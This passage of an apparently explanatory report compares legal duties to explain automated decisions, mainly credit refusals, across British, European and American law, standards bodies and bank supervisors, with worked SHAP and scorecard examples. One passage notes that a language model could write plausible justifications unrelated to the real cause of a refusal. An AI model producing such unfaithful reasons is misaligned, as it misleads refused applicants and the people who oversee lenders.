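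The safeguards are much like the European ones. The controller must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and requires controllers to consider how far profiling determined the outcome. Approval by an officer who always follows the score would probably not qualify. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could strengthen or weaken this protection without a new Act.

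"Information about the decision" is vaguer than an explanation, so a lender might claim to have complied by telling someone that a computer refused them. But people in Britain can still use Article 15 to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The main uncertainty is how British courts will interpret those words. They may take CK's case into account, but they don't have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after Britain left the EU's legal system.

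The 2020 guidance from the data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute goes further than the Act. It describes six kinds of explanation, which cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data used, fairness, safety and performance, and the effects on people. The guidance isn't binding, but a lender that followed it would give our applicant more than a list of weighted factors. For example, the applicant would know who is responsible for the decision, and so where to send proof that the debts belong to someone else.

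### Which methods could meet these demands

Lawyers and computer scientists have had trouble connecting these duties to explanation methods. In 2024, Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya, Marco Huber and others examined several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They concluded that each area needs explanations with different properties, and that existing methods don't fully provide them, mainly because they fall short on faithfulness and on estimating how reliable an explanation is. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes a newer systematic review, which finds that most academic work meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so.

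Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, try to make the connection between explanation methods and the Act's requirements explicit. They started with 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept the methods cited in at least ten of them. They then rated each method from 1 to 5 on several properties, and a legal expert identified which properties each part of the Act makes mandatory or desirable. A formula combines the ratings with the expert's judgments to give each method a score between 0 and 1 for each article.

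Here are some of their ratings for methods that a bank might use. DiCE is a program that searches for several different counterfactuals.

| Method | Names only inputs that matter | Misses no input that matters | Gives similar cases similar explanations | Resists manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

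The ratings are expert judgements. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and Sovrano and colleagues changed every one after reading the literature. They warn that the ratings only compare these methods with each other, and that a high final score doesn't prove legal compliance.

SHAP's ratings seem too high for our applicant's purposes. It gets a 5 for naming only inputs that matter, although conditional averaging can credit an input that the model never uses. It gets a 4 for stability across similar cases, but that rating doesn't cover repeated runs on the same case. Hwang and colleagues found that the top reason can change between such runs. A bank that sent the applicant such a reason would struggle to defend it as a principle "actually applied".

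DiCE comes closest to what the Court suggested in CK's case, but it gets the lowest rating for stability because its search starts from random points. Two people with nearly the same file could receive different advice. The bank could avoid this by choosing a few standard changes in advance, such as regular income or no debts, and rerunning its model with each change for everyone it refuses. The answers would be exact, and repeating the calculation would give the same result.

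No explanation method can supply everything that Article 86 requires. The required explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure, which depends on how the bank uses the system, including whether the officer saw the score before reading the file and how often officers override the score. The bank has to record this itself.

### Explaining a decision or justifying it

Górski doubts that better technical explanations would solve the problem. In Górski's view, companies tell people either too little, such as only that they used AI, or too much, such as formulas and weights with no clear connection to the person's situation. The result is a "regulatory fiction": companies formally comply, but the people they refuse gain nothing they can use.

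Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion and what justifies it. A judge may reach a verdict by intuition, for example, but the written judgment has to support it with law and evidence. Górski wants lenders to justify a refusal in a similar way, by legal, procedural and social standards. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal, or that someone aged 50 would have got the loan. Both statements could be true of the model without showing that the lender was entitled to count age that way.

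For our applicant, a justification would have to show why irregular income is a relevant and proportionate reason to refuse a loan of this size. This could help a seasonal worker who has always repaid on time, because the bank would have to defend its rule rather than just describe it. The judgment in CK's case gives Górski some support. The Court noted that people have a right to see their data partly so that they can check whether the controller is processing the data lawfully, and a description of the calculation alone may not let them do this.

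A bank could invent a justification after refusing someone. Its lawyers, or a language model like those that Arcuschin and colleagues tested, could write a plausible reason for almost any refusal. Without a faithful account of what the bank's decision model did, nobody could tell that the reason had nothing to do with the refusal.

Despite its title, Górski's paper allows for this, because the right it proposes includes a technical explanation as well as a legal justification. Cost is the harder problem, because a bank can run its model on three altered applications in less than a second, but a person may have to write or at least check each individual justification. The bank could reduce the cost by publishing one justification for each input it uses, with evidence that the input predicts repayment, and writing individual justifications only for applicants who object.

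## Duties to give reasons in United States law

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The duty is the same whether a computer or a loan officer decides, so our applicant wouldn't have to prove that no human was really involved, as they would under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### The letter to a refused borrower

The Act applies to lenders and to others who regularly take part in credit decisions. Its detailed rules, in Regulation B, require them to send an adverse action notice when they refuse an application, and generally when they close an account or worsen its terms. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. An adverse action notice must either state the lender's specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Business borrowers have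 similar rights, so the self-employed plumber who may have no right to reasons under European law could get them in the United States.

America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* says that a lender can't simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low, so "You scored 20 and needed 50" is not enough. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The notice must include a principal reason even if it looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car.

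Regulation B sets no maximum number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, and lenders usually give no more than four. If a score leads to neither approval nor refusal, and a loan officer then refuses the loan after reading the file, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose any credit score they used and up to four factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit checks. An applicant may therefore receive two different lists, one of the factors that lowered the score and one of the lender's reasons for refusing credit. Providing the first list doesn't excuse the lender from providing the second.

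### Turning a score into reasons

A lender that uses a scorecard can find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with an average. Under the commentary, the lender may use either the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or the average for all applicants.

Suppose a bank uses the scorecard 12.5 + 35a + 25b, where 35a is the points for income and 25b the points for debts, with a pass mark of 50. Applicants who just pass average 31.5 points for income and 6 for debts, and all applicants average 17.5 and 12.5. Our applicant gets no points for either. A second applicant, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, gets 21 points for income and 2.5 for debts, for a total of 36, so the bank refuses them too.

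| Compared with | Points our applicant lost | Points the second applicant lost |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | Income 31.5, debts 6 | Income 10.5, debts 3.5 |
| All applicants | Income 17.5, debts 12.5 | Income 0, debts 10 |

The second applicant's letter would put income first under one method and leave it out under the other. The commentary allows both.

Most machine-learning models don't award separate points for each factor, so lenders often use SHAP or a similar attribution method instead:

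1. Choose a reference group, such as applicants whom the bank only just approved.
2. Calculate how much each input lowered the refused applicant's score compared with that group.
3. Add together inputs that describe the same thing, such as several measures of debt.
4. Translate the largest losses, usually up to four, into standard phrases called reason codes.

The grouping in step 3 can change the main reason. If an applicant loses 10 points for income and 6 points for each of three measures of debt, income is the main reason when the bank lists the debt measures separately, but debt is, with 18 points in total, when the bank combines them.

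The commentary requires reasons to relate only to factors actually scored. SHAP with conditional averaging risks breaking this rule because it can attribute part of a decision to an input that the model never uses. Marginal averaging is safer. A lender could stop the top reason from changing between runs by reusing the same comparison sample, but the order of nearly equal reasons would still be arbitrary.

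Some lenders also constrain the model so that improving an input can never lower the score. Without this constraint, a letter could correctly name irregular income as a reason even though making income slightly more regular would lower the score, as at bank B in the earlier example.

### What two accurate reasons leave out

Now suppose the bank uses its original formula, 20 + 20a + 10b + 30ab, and its applicants are spread evenly over both inputs. The average score is 42.5, which is 22.5 points above our applicant's. Marginal SHAP attributes 13.75 of those points to income and 8.75 to debts. The bank's letter gives two reasons, "irregular income" and "level of debt". Both are accurate, and no principal reason is missing.

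Another bank might score people by 20 + 35a + 30b, with the same pass mark. It would refuse our applicant for the same two reasons. At that bank, regular income alone would raise the score to 55, and clearing the debts alone would raise it to 50, so either would be enough. At our bank, the same changes would raise it only to 40 and 30, so neither alone would be enough. The applicant can't tell from the letter whether they have to fix one problem or both.

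The CFPB commentary doesn't require a lender's letter to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". But our bank may still add the three altered scores that would help it comply with European law.

### The circulars of 2022 and 2023

In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB advised that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that the algorithm's complexity is no defence. In a footnote, it warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check that these approximations are accurate, which may be impossible for some opaque models.

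A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the checklist of reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. It said lenders could not simply choose the closest reason on the list if that reason did not accurately reflect why they refused credit. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. The same problem could arise if a bank's model gave a low score to someone with a permanent job because their employer pays them at irregular intervals. The sample form offers "temporary or irregular employment", which describes the type of job rather than the regularity of income.

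The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This removed the bureau's interpretation, but the statute still requires specific reasons, and the commentary still requires them to match the factors scored. A lender that argued that its model was too complex to explain would have as weak a case as before, though it may have less reason to expect a challenge from the bureau.

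The CFPB's November 2025 proposal to change Regulation B concerned discrimination claims and special lending programmes, not the content of notices. CustomsMobile's copy of the federal text, *Appendix C to Part 1002*, still included the sample forms in August 2026.

The Act lets borrowers sue for their losses, legal costs and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, so they don't have to rely on the bureau. However, someone who receives a plausible but false reason may never find out that they have a case.

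### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap. Hansson said that customer service staff couldn't explain the difference and blamed the algorithm. Many people concluded that the card discriminated against women.

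New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination by Goldman Sachs, which issued the card. The bank could identify the factors behind the decisions people had complained about, such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. But the department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Some customers had assumed that spouses who share their finances must get the same terms, although lenders can look at each person's own credit history.

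The bank had reasons for its credit limits, but customers had no useful way to get them. Adverse action notices don't fully solve this problem, because an applicant who gets a low limit without having asked for a particular one has usually not been refused anything. Better letters might have resolved many of the complaints, but determining whether the bank's decisions were discriminatory required data on hundreds of thousands of applicants.

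### What Colorado will require from January 2027

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) extends beyond credit to education, jobs, housing, insurance, health care and essential public services. It replaces the state's 2024 AI law, which never took effect, and applies from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the new law.

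The act covers systems whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result. A loan officer who takes the score into account is therefore covered, even if they sometimes override it. The organisation using the system has duties at three points:

- Before using the system, it must give notice that it does so. A prominent public notice is enough.
- Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain the person's rights and how to request details such as the system's developer and the types and sources of personal data used.
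- On request, it must explain how to obtain and correct inaccurate data, and offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The reviewer must have training and the power to change the decision. They must also consider the primary evidence, know the principal factors behind the output, and not simply default to it. These requirements address overreliance more directly than most laws do, but the rule against defaulting to the output is hard to enforce. The state could check how often reviewers change a decision, although a low rate might only mean that the system is usually right.

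The statute itself doesn't require the organisation to give its reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in draft in August, would add that requirement. It would also make organisations disclose any score or inference behind a principal reason, and the personal data that produced it. For example, a tenant charged a larger deposit would learn that a system had rated their risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100, based on their rental history and credit score.

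This would matter most outside lending, since federal law already requires lenders to give borrowers reasons. Someone in Kyle Behm's position could learn their test result from the employer instead of from a friend. Under the draft, our applicant would also be told the score of 20. But "credit score and length of employment" would count as a specific enough statement of reasons, so the bank could still list the two problems without saying that the applicant needs to fix both.

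In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) considers that the state's August draft of the rules goes well beyond the statute. The state revised the draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues that parts of the revision still exceed the statute and asks for at least another year to comply. The attorney general has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The final rules are due by 1 January.

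A lender can use its federal notice to comply with the Colorado act if it adds whatever the act requires beyond federal law. It can withhold trade secrets, but must tell the applicant it has done so. Unlike the European court's ruling in CK's case, the act doesn't require a court or regulator to weigh the claim of secrecy first.

California's new rules start on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules apply only where a system makes a significant decision without real human involvement, but let people ask how the system processed their information and what output it produced. Colorado therefore covers more decisions than California but requires less detail about the calculation.

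### Explaining software so that it isn't a medical device

A patient has no comparable federal right to learn why a medical AI system made a recommendation. Instead, federal law gives developers an incentive to explain recommendations to doctors. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors.
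- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional rather than a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software that fails any of these conditions, and may require evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale. A system that flags a scan fails the first condition, even if it provides a good heat map.

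The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The agency expects the developer to give professionals enough information to check a recommendation, even if the software is complex or secret. This information includes a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, the data used to develop and test it, and anything missing from the patient's record that could affect the result. The guidance doesn't exclude opaque models as such, but a bare risk score from one would not meet this standard.

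Software that supports time-critical decisions, such as an alert that a patient may be having a stroke, also fails the independent-review test, because the professional has too little time to check it. The new guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

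The test assumes that doctors who can review the basis of a recommendation won't rely on it too much. Misleading citations swayed physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues, which gives reason to doubt this. The exemption also treats explanation as a substitute for FDA review, and it is a poor one by London's standard of testing first.

### Who gets the reasons, and what they can do with them

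| Duty | Who receives the information | What they receive | What follows if it is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal credit notice | The borrower | Specific principal reasons | The borrower can sue, and regulators can act |
| Colorado's act | The person with the adverse decision | The system's role and their rights, plus reasons if the final rules require them | Only the attorney general can enforce the act |
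| FDA's independent-review test | The health professional | The basis of the recommendation | The FDA can regulate the software as a device |

In Colorado, our applicant could combine the first two. The federal notice would list debts as a reason, so the applicant might request the data on file and discover that the debts belong to someone else. Under the state act, the applicant could then correct the record and ask for a human review. But if the bank refused to review the decision, the applicant couldn't sue under that act. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), until 2030 the attorney general must give the bank 60 days to fix the problem before taking action, if a fix seems possible.

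## What standards bodies and financial supervisors ask for

European and American laws require explanations that are meaningful, clear or specific, but give little guidance on how to measure those qualities. Standards bodies have tried to define them. Financial supervisors, who check that banks and insurers are run safely, mainly want to know whether a bank understands its model well enough to rely on it.

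### Four principles from NIST

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wrote one of the best-known sets of definitions for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency. The principles apply to our applicant as follows:

- "Explanation" means that the system gives evidence or reasons for its output. The reasons don't have to be true, so a letter that wrongly blamed the applicant's postcode would satisfy this principle.
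- "Meaningful" means that the intended reader can understand the explanation. The bank's formula may be meaningful to an auditor, while the applicant may be better off with the scores for a few changed applications.
- "Explanation accuracy" means that the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output. A letter based on LIME's wide fit would fail, because the bank never used that formula. But an accurate explanation can describe a wrong decision, such as a refusal based on somebody else's debts.
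- "Knowledge limits" means that the system works only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough. Suppose our applicant had just moved from abroad, and the bank's software recorded the missing credit history as a = 0 and b = 0. The model would return a score of 20 as usual, when it should report that it can't score this person.

Most explanation methods don't satisfy the last principle. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual software will explain a score even if the model should never have produced it.

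In their draft, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) also assessed how well people's own explanations follow the principles. These explanations are often inaccurate because people misread their own motives, as Zerilli and colleagues pointed out.

Two later NIST documents, both voluntary, cover explainability but don't add a test for explanations or specify how accurate they must be. The AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 lists "explainable and interpretable" among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and calls for organisations to explain, validate and document their models. A 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests techniques such as gradient-based attribution and changing a prompt to see how the answer changes.

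Definitions of even the basic terms vary. In *Managing explanations*, a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so. They note that NIST's 2023 definitions are the other way round. A bank that promises "explainability" should therefore say whether it will explain why the model produced an output or how.

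### International standards without a pass mark

The standards bodies ISO and IEC define explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. They add in a note that this means answering "why?" without arguing that the result was the best one.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification published in 2025, describes methods of explanation and helps organisations choose among them. The choice depends on who needs the explanation, what they want it for, and whether the system is still being designed or already in use. A bank could use the specification to choose SHAP values for its auditors and counterfactuals for its applicants. Following the specification does not show that the resulting explanation is correct.

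The engineering association IEEE has published a guide, IEEE 2894, that classifies explanation techniques, describes when they are needed and discusses how to evaluate them. IEEE also started a project, P2976, to define what a system must do to count as partly or fully explainable.

IEEE 7001, an older standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closer to providing a test. It grades systems from 0 to 5 for each of several audiences. For users, level 1 requires documentation, level 3 requires an explanation on request of what the system just did, and level 4 requires an account of what it would do in a situation the user describes. Our bank could reach level 4 by letting applicants try out changes to their applications, much as Huang and Grote propose. An assessor can check whether that function exists, but the standard grades systems on the kind of explanation they offer, not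 on how closely it matches the calculation.

None of these documents sets a pass mark for faithfulness. Setting one now would be hard because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, there are no universally accepted metrics for whether an explanation is correct or complete. The tests researchers use can give a method a higher score for assigning importance to a suppressor such as the payday effect.

### Europe's unfinished standards

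Standards matter more in Europe because they have a legal effect under the AI Act. If a high-risk AI system conforms to a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirements that the standard covers. Companies that don't use the standard have to show compliance in some other way.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records delays to these standards. The European Commission requested them in May 2023 from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management systems for organisations that provide AI, came out in October 2026. The rest were still in development.

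Two of the unfinished standards are relevant to explanations. The draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The other would adopt ISO/IEC 12792, an international standard that classifies the information organisations can disclose about an AI system. Until prEN 18229-1 is finished, developers have no harmonised standard for judging whether an output is clear enough for our loan officer to interpret. The quality management standard can require a developer to have a procedure for writing instructions, but those instructions could still be of little use to the officer.

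### Six kinds of explanation in British guidance

In 2020, Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute published guidance that is more useful to an applicant than most standards, because it starts from what people might want to know.

| Type of explanation | What our applicant might learn |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Fixing only income or only debts would not be enough |
| Responsibility | Which team runs the model, and who can review the refusal |
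| Data | Which debts the bank counted, and where the records came from |
| Fairness | How the bank checks for discrimination |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the model is |
| Impact | How the bank has considered the effects of a refusal on people |

The guidance also separates explanations of a particular result from explanations of how the organisation designed and ran the system. Under the guidance, organisations should choose which types of explanation to put first based on the setting, the data, the urgency of the decision, its impact and the audience. A bank might put rationale and data explanations first for a refused applicant, while a hospital using AI in an emergency might put safety explanations first.

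The regulator put the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, because the Act changed the rules on automated decisions. The guidance's six types of explanation don't depend on the old wording of Article 22, so a lender can still use them.

### How financial supervisors treat opaque models

Supervisors mostly deal with explanation through rules on model risk, the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from five countries and found that only a couple mentioned explainability by name. But in many of the guidelines, supervisors expect directors to understand models well enough to challenge them, and require independent staff to check that a model's design is sound. Both are hard to do when the model is opaque. Supervisors also require stricter checks for riskier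 models and count complexity as a risk, so the demand for explanation is greatest for the models that are hardest to explain.

Models bought from suppliers add to the problem. In a 2024 British survey, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. American and Japanese guidelines have allowed banks to adapt their checks when a supplier withholds information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter, treating a supplier's model as unfit for use if a bank doesn't fully understand it.

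Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could sometimes waive part of the explanation requirement. The model would have to perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones, fall only a little short on explainability, and come with safeguards. The bank might have to compare it with simpler models under various conditions. Judging by the benchmark results reported earlier, a bank replacing an explainable boosting machine with boosted trees would struggle to show a large enough gain, but one using the newest neural networks for tabular data might succeed.

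*Guideline E-23* (2025), from OSFI, Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, is similarly flexible. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. The explanation it requires can vary with the law and with a model's purpose, autonomy and effects on customers. Reviewers independent of the developers may confirm that outputs are "appropriately explainable". For "black box approaches", an institution should consider whether it needs other controls. It can approve a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them, or if those responsible justify using the model anyway. OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline does not prohibit any type of model.

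American supervisors loosened their guidance in April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other agencies jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It replaces guidance from 2011 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It treats measures of interpretability as one option for checking a model's design, alongside comparison with other models. Supervisors won't criticize banks just for failing to follow the guidance, but they can still act on illegal or unsafe practices.

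In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which supervises national banks, also withdrew a handbook booklet. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the agency's 2021 handbook had said that banks should determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use.

The new American guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. A language model that decided loan applications would fall outside it, but the bank would still have to control the model's risks and give refused applicants specific reasons. The agencies said they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI.

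### What a bank can do instead of explaining

Supervisors accept several substitutes for a full explanation, all of which our bank could use:

- It could test outcomes. If 3% of approved borrowers in some score range should default and 6% do, the model needs correcting.
- It could limit use, for example by letting the model decide only small loans.
- It could monitor the model, including changes in the people who apply, and score the same application repeatedly to check that the result is stable.
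- It could set a circuit breaker, which stops the model automatically. Suppose a software fault starts recording wages paid every four weeks as irregular, and refusals jump from 30% of applications to 55%. The breaker would halt the decisions before thousands more people were refused.
- It could keep a fallback. OSFI recommends keeping a retired model for a time, so the bank could return to its old scorecard while it repaired the fault.

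This is close to what London proposes for medicine, and it has the same weaknesses in lending. The bank can't test its refusals unless it lends to some of the people it would normally refuse. A wrong record that affects only our applicant won't noticeably change the average or trip the breaker.

Some substitutes protect only the bank and its depositors. Banks must hold capital, money of their own that can absorb losses, and some use their own models to calculate how much. International rules limit how far these models can reduce the amount below what a standard method gives. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter limit for complex AI. If the model underestimated risk, the bank would have more capital to cover the losses, but this would not help someone it had wrongly refused.

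### Doubts about the human reviewer

A common safeguard is to have a person check an AI system's outputs. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, thought retaining overall accountability was more important than this check. The next month, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that relying on a person to check every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

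The experiments on overreliance support these doubts even where reviewers have time to check. A loan officer who approves whatever the model recommends adds little protection. But accountability for the whole system doesn't replace a reviewer who notices that the debts in our applicant's file are wrong. A bank could have reviewers study the disputed decisions properly instead of glancing at every one.

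Under the Financial Stability Board's draft practices, as described by Linklaters, the level of human oversight would depend on a system's risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. Lai (2026), in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, reported the release of the Board's 12 sound practices in October.

### Flexible wording or fixed methods

Phrases like "appropriately explainable" allow explanations that reveal almost nothing. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeat an example from international insurance guidance, in which a customer learns from SHAP that driving history had a 40% impact on their premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Our bank could similarly write that irregular income accounted for 58% of the applicant's shortfall against an ideal customer and debts for 42%. A bank that used the formula 20 + 35a + 25b would send the same letter, even though regular income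 alone would secure the loan there but not at our bank.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the advisory group favour a broader definition of explainability for generative AI, based partly on whether systems behave as intended. Under that definition, a bank could count good test results towards explainability even if it couldn't explain a decision to an applicant.

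Firms at roundtables summarised by the Bank of England (2026) said that broad principles left them room to innovate. Google, which sells AI to banks, has argued that testing outcomes should be the main way to satisfy regulators.

They also have a good argument against naming methods in rules. If a supervisor had required SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it in 2017, lenders might now have to use conditional averages, which can attribute a decision to an input that the model ignores. Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, warn that attribution tools rely on assumptions about data that rarely hold. The insurance guidance comes close to naming a method. It suggests that supervisors could make the use of complex AI conditional on tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising their limitations.

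A supervisor could avoid both problems by letting banks choose the explanation method and checking whether the explanations are correct. Every refusal letter would have to state what the bank's model would have decided if a few details were different, such as if the applicant had a regular income, no debts, or both. The supervisor would pick 300 letters at random and rerun the model on the changed applications. If every stated result was right, the supervisor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the bank's letters were wrong. The bank could use SHAP, a scorecard or anything else to write the letters, and could switch to a better method without waiting for new rules.

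The supervisor would have to choose the changes, because a bank might otherwise report only that a perfect customer would have been approved. The supervisor would also need to confirm that the model it reran was the one that made the decisions. This test would catch misleading statements about the model, but someone would still have to check that the debts on file are correct.
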